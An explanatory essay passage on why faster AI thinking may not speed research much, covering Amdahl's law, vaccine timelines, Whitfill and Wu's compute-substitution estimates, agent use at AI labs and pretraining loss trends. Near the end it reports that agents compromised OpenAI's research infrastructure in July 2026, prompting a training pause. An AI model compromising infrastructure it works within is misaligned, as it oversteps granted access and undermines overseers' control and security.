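Another reason may be that smaller improvements take more testing to detect, even when each test is quick. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Reliably detecting a one-point gain takes more than 100,000 games at typical draw rates, and that number quadruples each time the gain halves.

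AI has made progress on algorithms since August, though most of it is theoretical. In October, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI published AI-generated methods for multiplying integers and computing the Fourier transform (a basic tool of signal processing) in very slightly fewer steps than the best previous methods.

Checking can also become the slow part of mathematics. The day after OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Proof checkers such as the one used on the invariant subspace result can remove most of this delay, if someone has correctly translated the statement into the checker's formal language. People may still take much longer to understand a proof than an AI takes to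 find one.

### Waiting for patients

Medicine is much closer to what Kelly describes. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so faster design could have saved at most two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December.

The short design time is slightly misleading, since the designers relied on years of research into related viruses. Faster thinking might have shortened some of that research, but almost none of the remaining eleven months depended on how quickly anyone could think.

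The same vaccine also supports Yudkowsky's argument about investment. New vaccines had often taken ten years or more. Governments paid companies to overlap their trials and build factories before the results came in, so development went roughly ten times faster without anyone thinking faster. Trials of treatments for slow diseases are harder to shorten. If a drug is supposed to delay dementia by five years, researchers have to wait to see whether it does.

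Better thinking could help drug development more than faster thinking. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, often because they don't work well enough. An AI that could predict which one would succeed could save the cost of the other nine trials, though the successful drug's trial would take as long as before.

### Can thinking replace computing?

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, which takes time and computing power, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if thinking became abundant. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments.

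Erdil's chip calculations concerned how fast an AI can think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much that thinking could achieve if the computing for experiments stayed the same. They start with an equation much like the one by Jones in the previous section:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of AI algorithms, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking, whether by people or by AI. Theta (θ) sets the overall pace, phi (φ) measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is again the duplication parameter. The function F combines computing and thinking into a single research input:

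F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Gamma (γ) is the weight given to computing. Sigma (σ), the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is ½, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

The table gives equal weight to both inputs and shows how much F grows if thinking increases and computing stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
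|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 323,000 |

If σ is below 1, limited computing caps research input, however much thinking there is. Whitfill and Wu think an intelligence explosion through software alone is implausible in that case. If σ is above 1, there is no such cap, and an explosion depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

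Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company trying to minimize its costs should increase its computing per employee by σ%.

When they measured computing by its raw amount, they estimated σ at 2.58. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their costs grew, which is what happens when companies can easily replace one input with another.

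Raw computing may be the wrong measure, though, because as the best models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments close to the size of the best models each company could run. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

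The estimates differ so much because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose, even compared with wages. Large experiments became more expensive because the best models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This looks like a response to lower prices if we use the price of computing, but like spending on a necessity despite higher prices if we use the price of a large experiment.

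Counting large experiments seems more realistic, but the data for that estimate are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments in their data never changes, and they warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate isn't very secure either, since a different way of calculating the price of computing reduced it to 0.89.

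These figures also describe companies with human researchers. A team of AIs might be better at predicting full-scale results from small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the size were equally informative, the same computing power could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this advantage, but they base their conclusions on the assumption that it stays constant as the researchers improve.

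### How much faster are the AI companies?

AI agents now do enough work inside the leading companies that outsiders can look for these bottlenecks directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By October, The Rundown AI reports, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day.

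Progress sped up much less than these numbers might suggest. In a survey for the follow-up report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. If the smaller team with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. That is a large gain, but far smaller than 5.7 extra researchers would provide if they were as useful as people.

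Agents also succeed at some kinds of work much more often than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Between March and October, their success rate on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%, though part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

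By Amdahl's law, tasks that agents can't do should take up a growing share of the researchers' time. OpenAI expects this, and says computing may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more computing than a year earlier, so the agents don't account for the whole increase.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, weighted by how long the work would take people, compared with less than 1% in February. If that work had taken no human time and the rest had stayed the same, the company's research and development would have been about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

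The measured speedup was larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. So if AI caused the speedup, it must also have helped people with much of the work they still led. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

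This is probably the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but it has serious weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

A rival explanation is that progress sped up because companies began training models to reason at length. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, which might be because it made the same improvement later. Epoch AI's *Have AI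 capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds that three of four measures of AI progress have sped up, apparently because of reasoning models.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and investment.

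Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. If writing code takes a quarter of a research team's time, even writing it instantly would make the team only a third faster. A change of that size would be hard to see in an index that tracks a few models a year.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have been thinking of newer work than the October report covered, or of individual improvements too small to change the trend. A measured index is better evidence about the overall pace than a remark in an interview, but it may take longer to show a change.

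### A sudden fall in prediction error

The most dramatic sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed collection of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

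Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, making loss fall seven times as fast would take about seven times as many tenfold increases in effective compute each year. No company can buy hardware that quickly, so much of the speedup would have to come from better methods, a backlog of earlier improvements or a sudden increase in the size of training runs.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, people had already done most of the thinking, and the improvements merely arrived together.

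A rough calculation suggests that a backlog could explain much of the jump. If the faster fall lasted eight months, the loss fell by an average of about 0.056 a year over those months and the two years before them. Even with the backlog spread over that whole period, this is two and a half times the earlier rate. Larger training runs, better methods or help from AI could each explain the remaining acceleration.

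Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and points out that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write useful code.

Broader measures of capability have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use additional output, which would include longer reasoning. If so, a model that predicts text much better might gain less than expected on tests that reward long thinking.

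### Organisations and approval

People can also be a bottleneck when they decide what to do with the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended tasks.

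The mathematical results and the uneven success rates at OpenAI both fit this. Open-ended research may be the harder test, because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents' poor performance there as an unresolved bottleneck, but says rapid progress might be possible without resolving it. It also warns that some bottlenecks become visible only after others disappear. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

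The argument about organisations is stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. A hospital may take years to change how its doctors work, and its patients and regulators have to agree. AI researchers already use agents all day, and a company that adopts them slowly risks falling behind its competitors.

Even so, AI companies sometimes slow down on purpose. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing that researchers used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week. The researchers shifted computing to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict, since the resources moved to where they could still be useful.

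Approval takes time in ordinary work too. Anthropic describes Claude finding a fault in a broken data pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. If the repair takes ten minutes and the engineer answers an hour later, running Claude a thousand times faster would cut the total from 70 minutes to about 60. Anthropic could save the remaining hour by letting Claude deploy its own repairs, but then no person would check them first.
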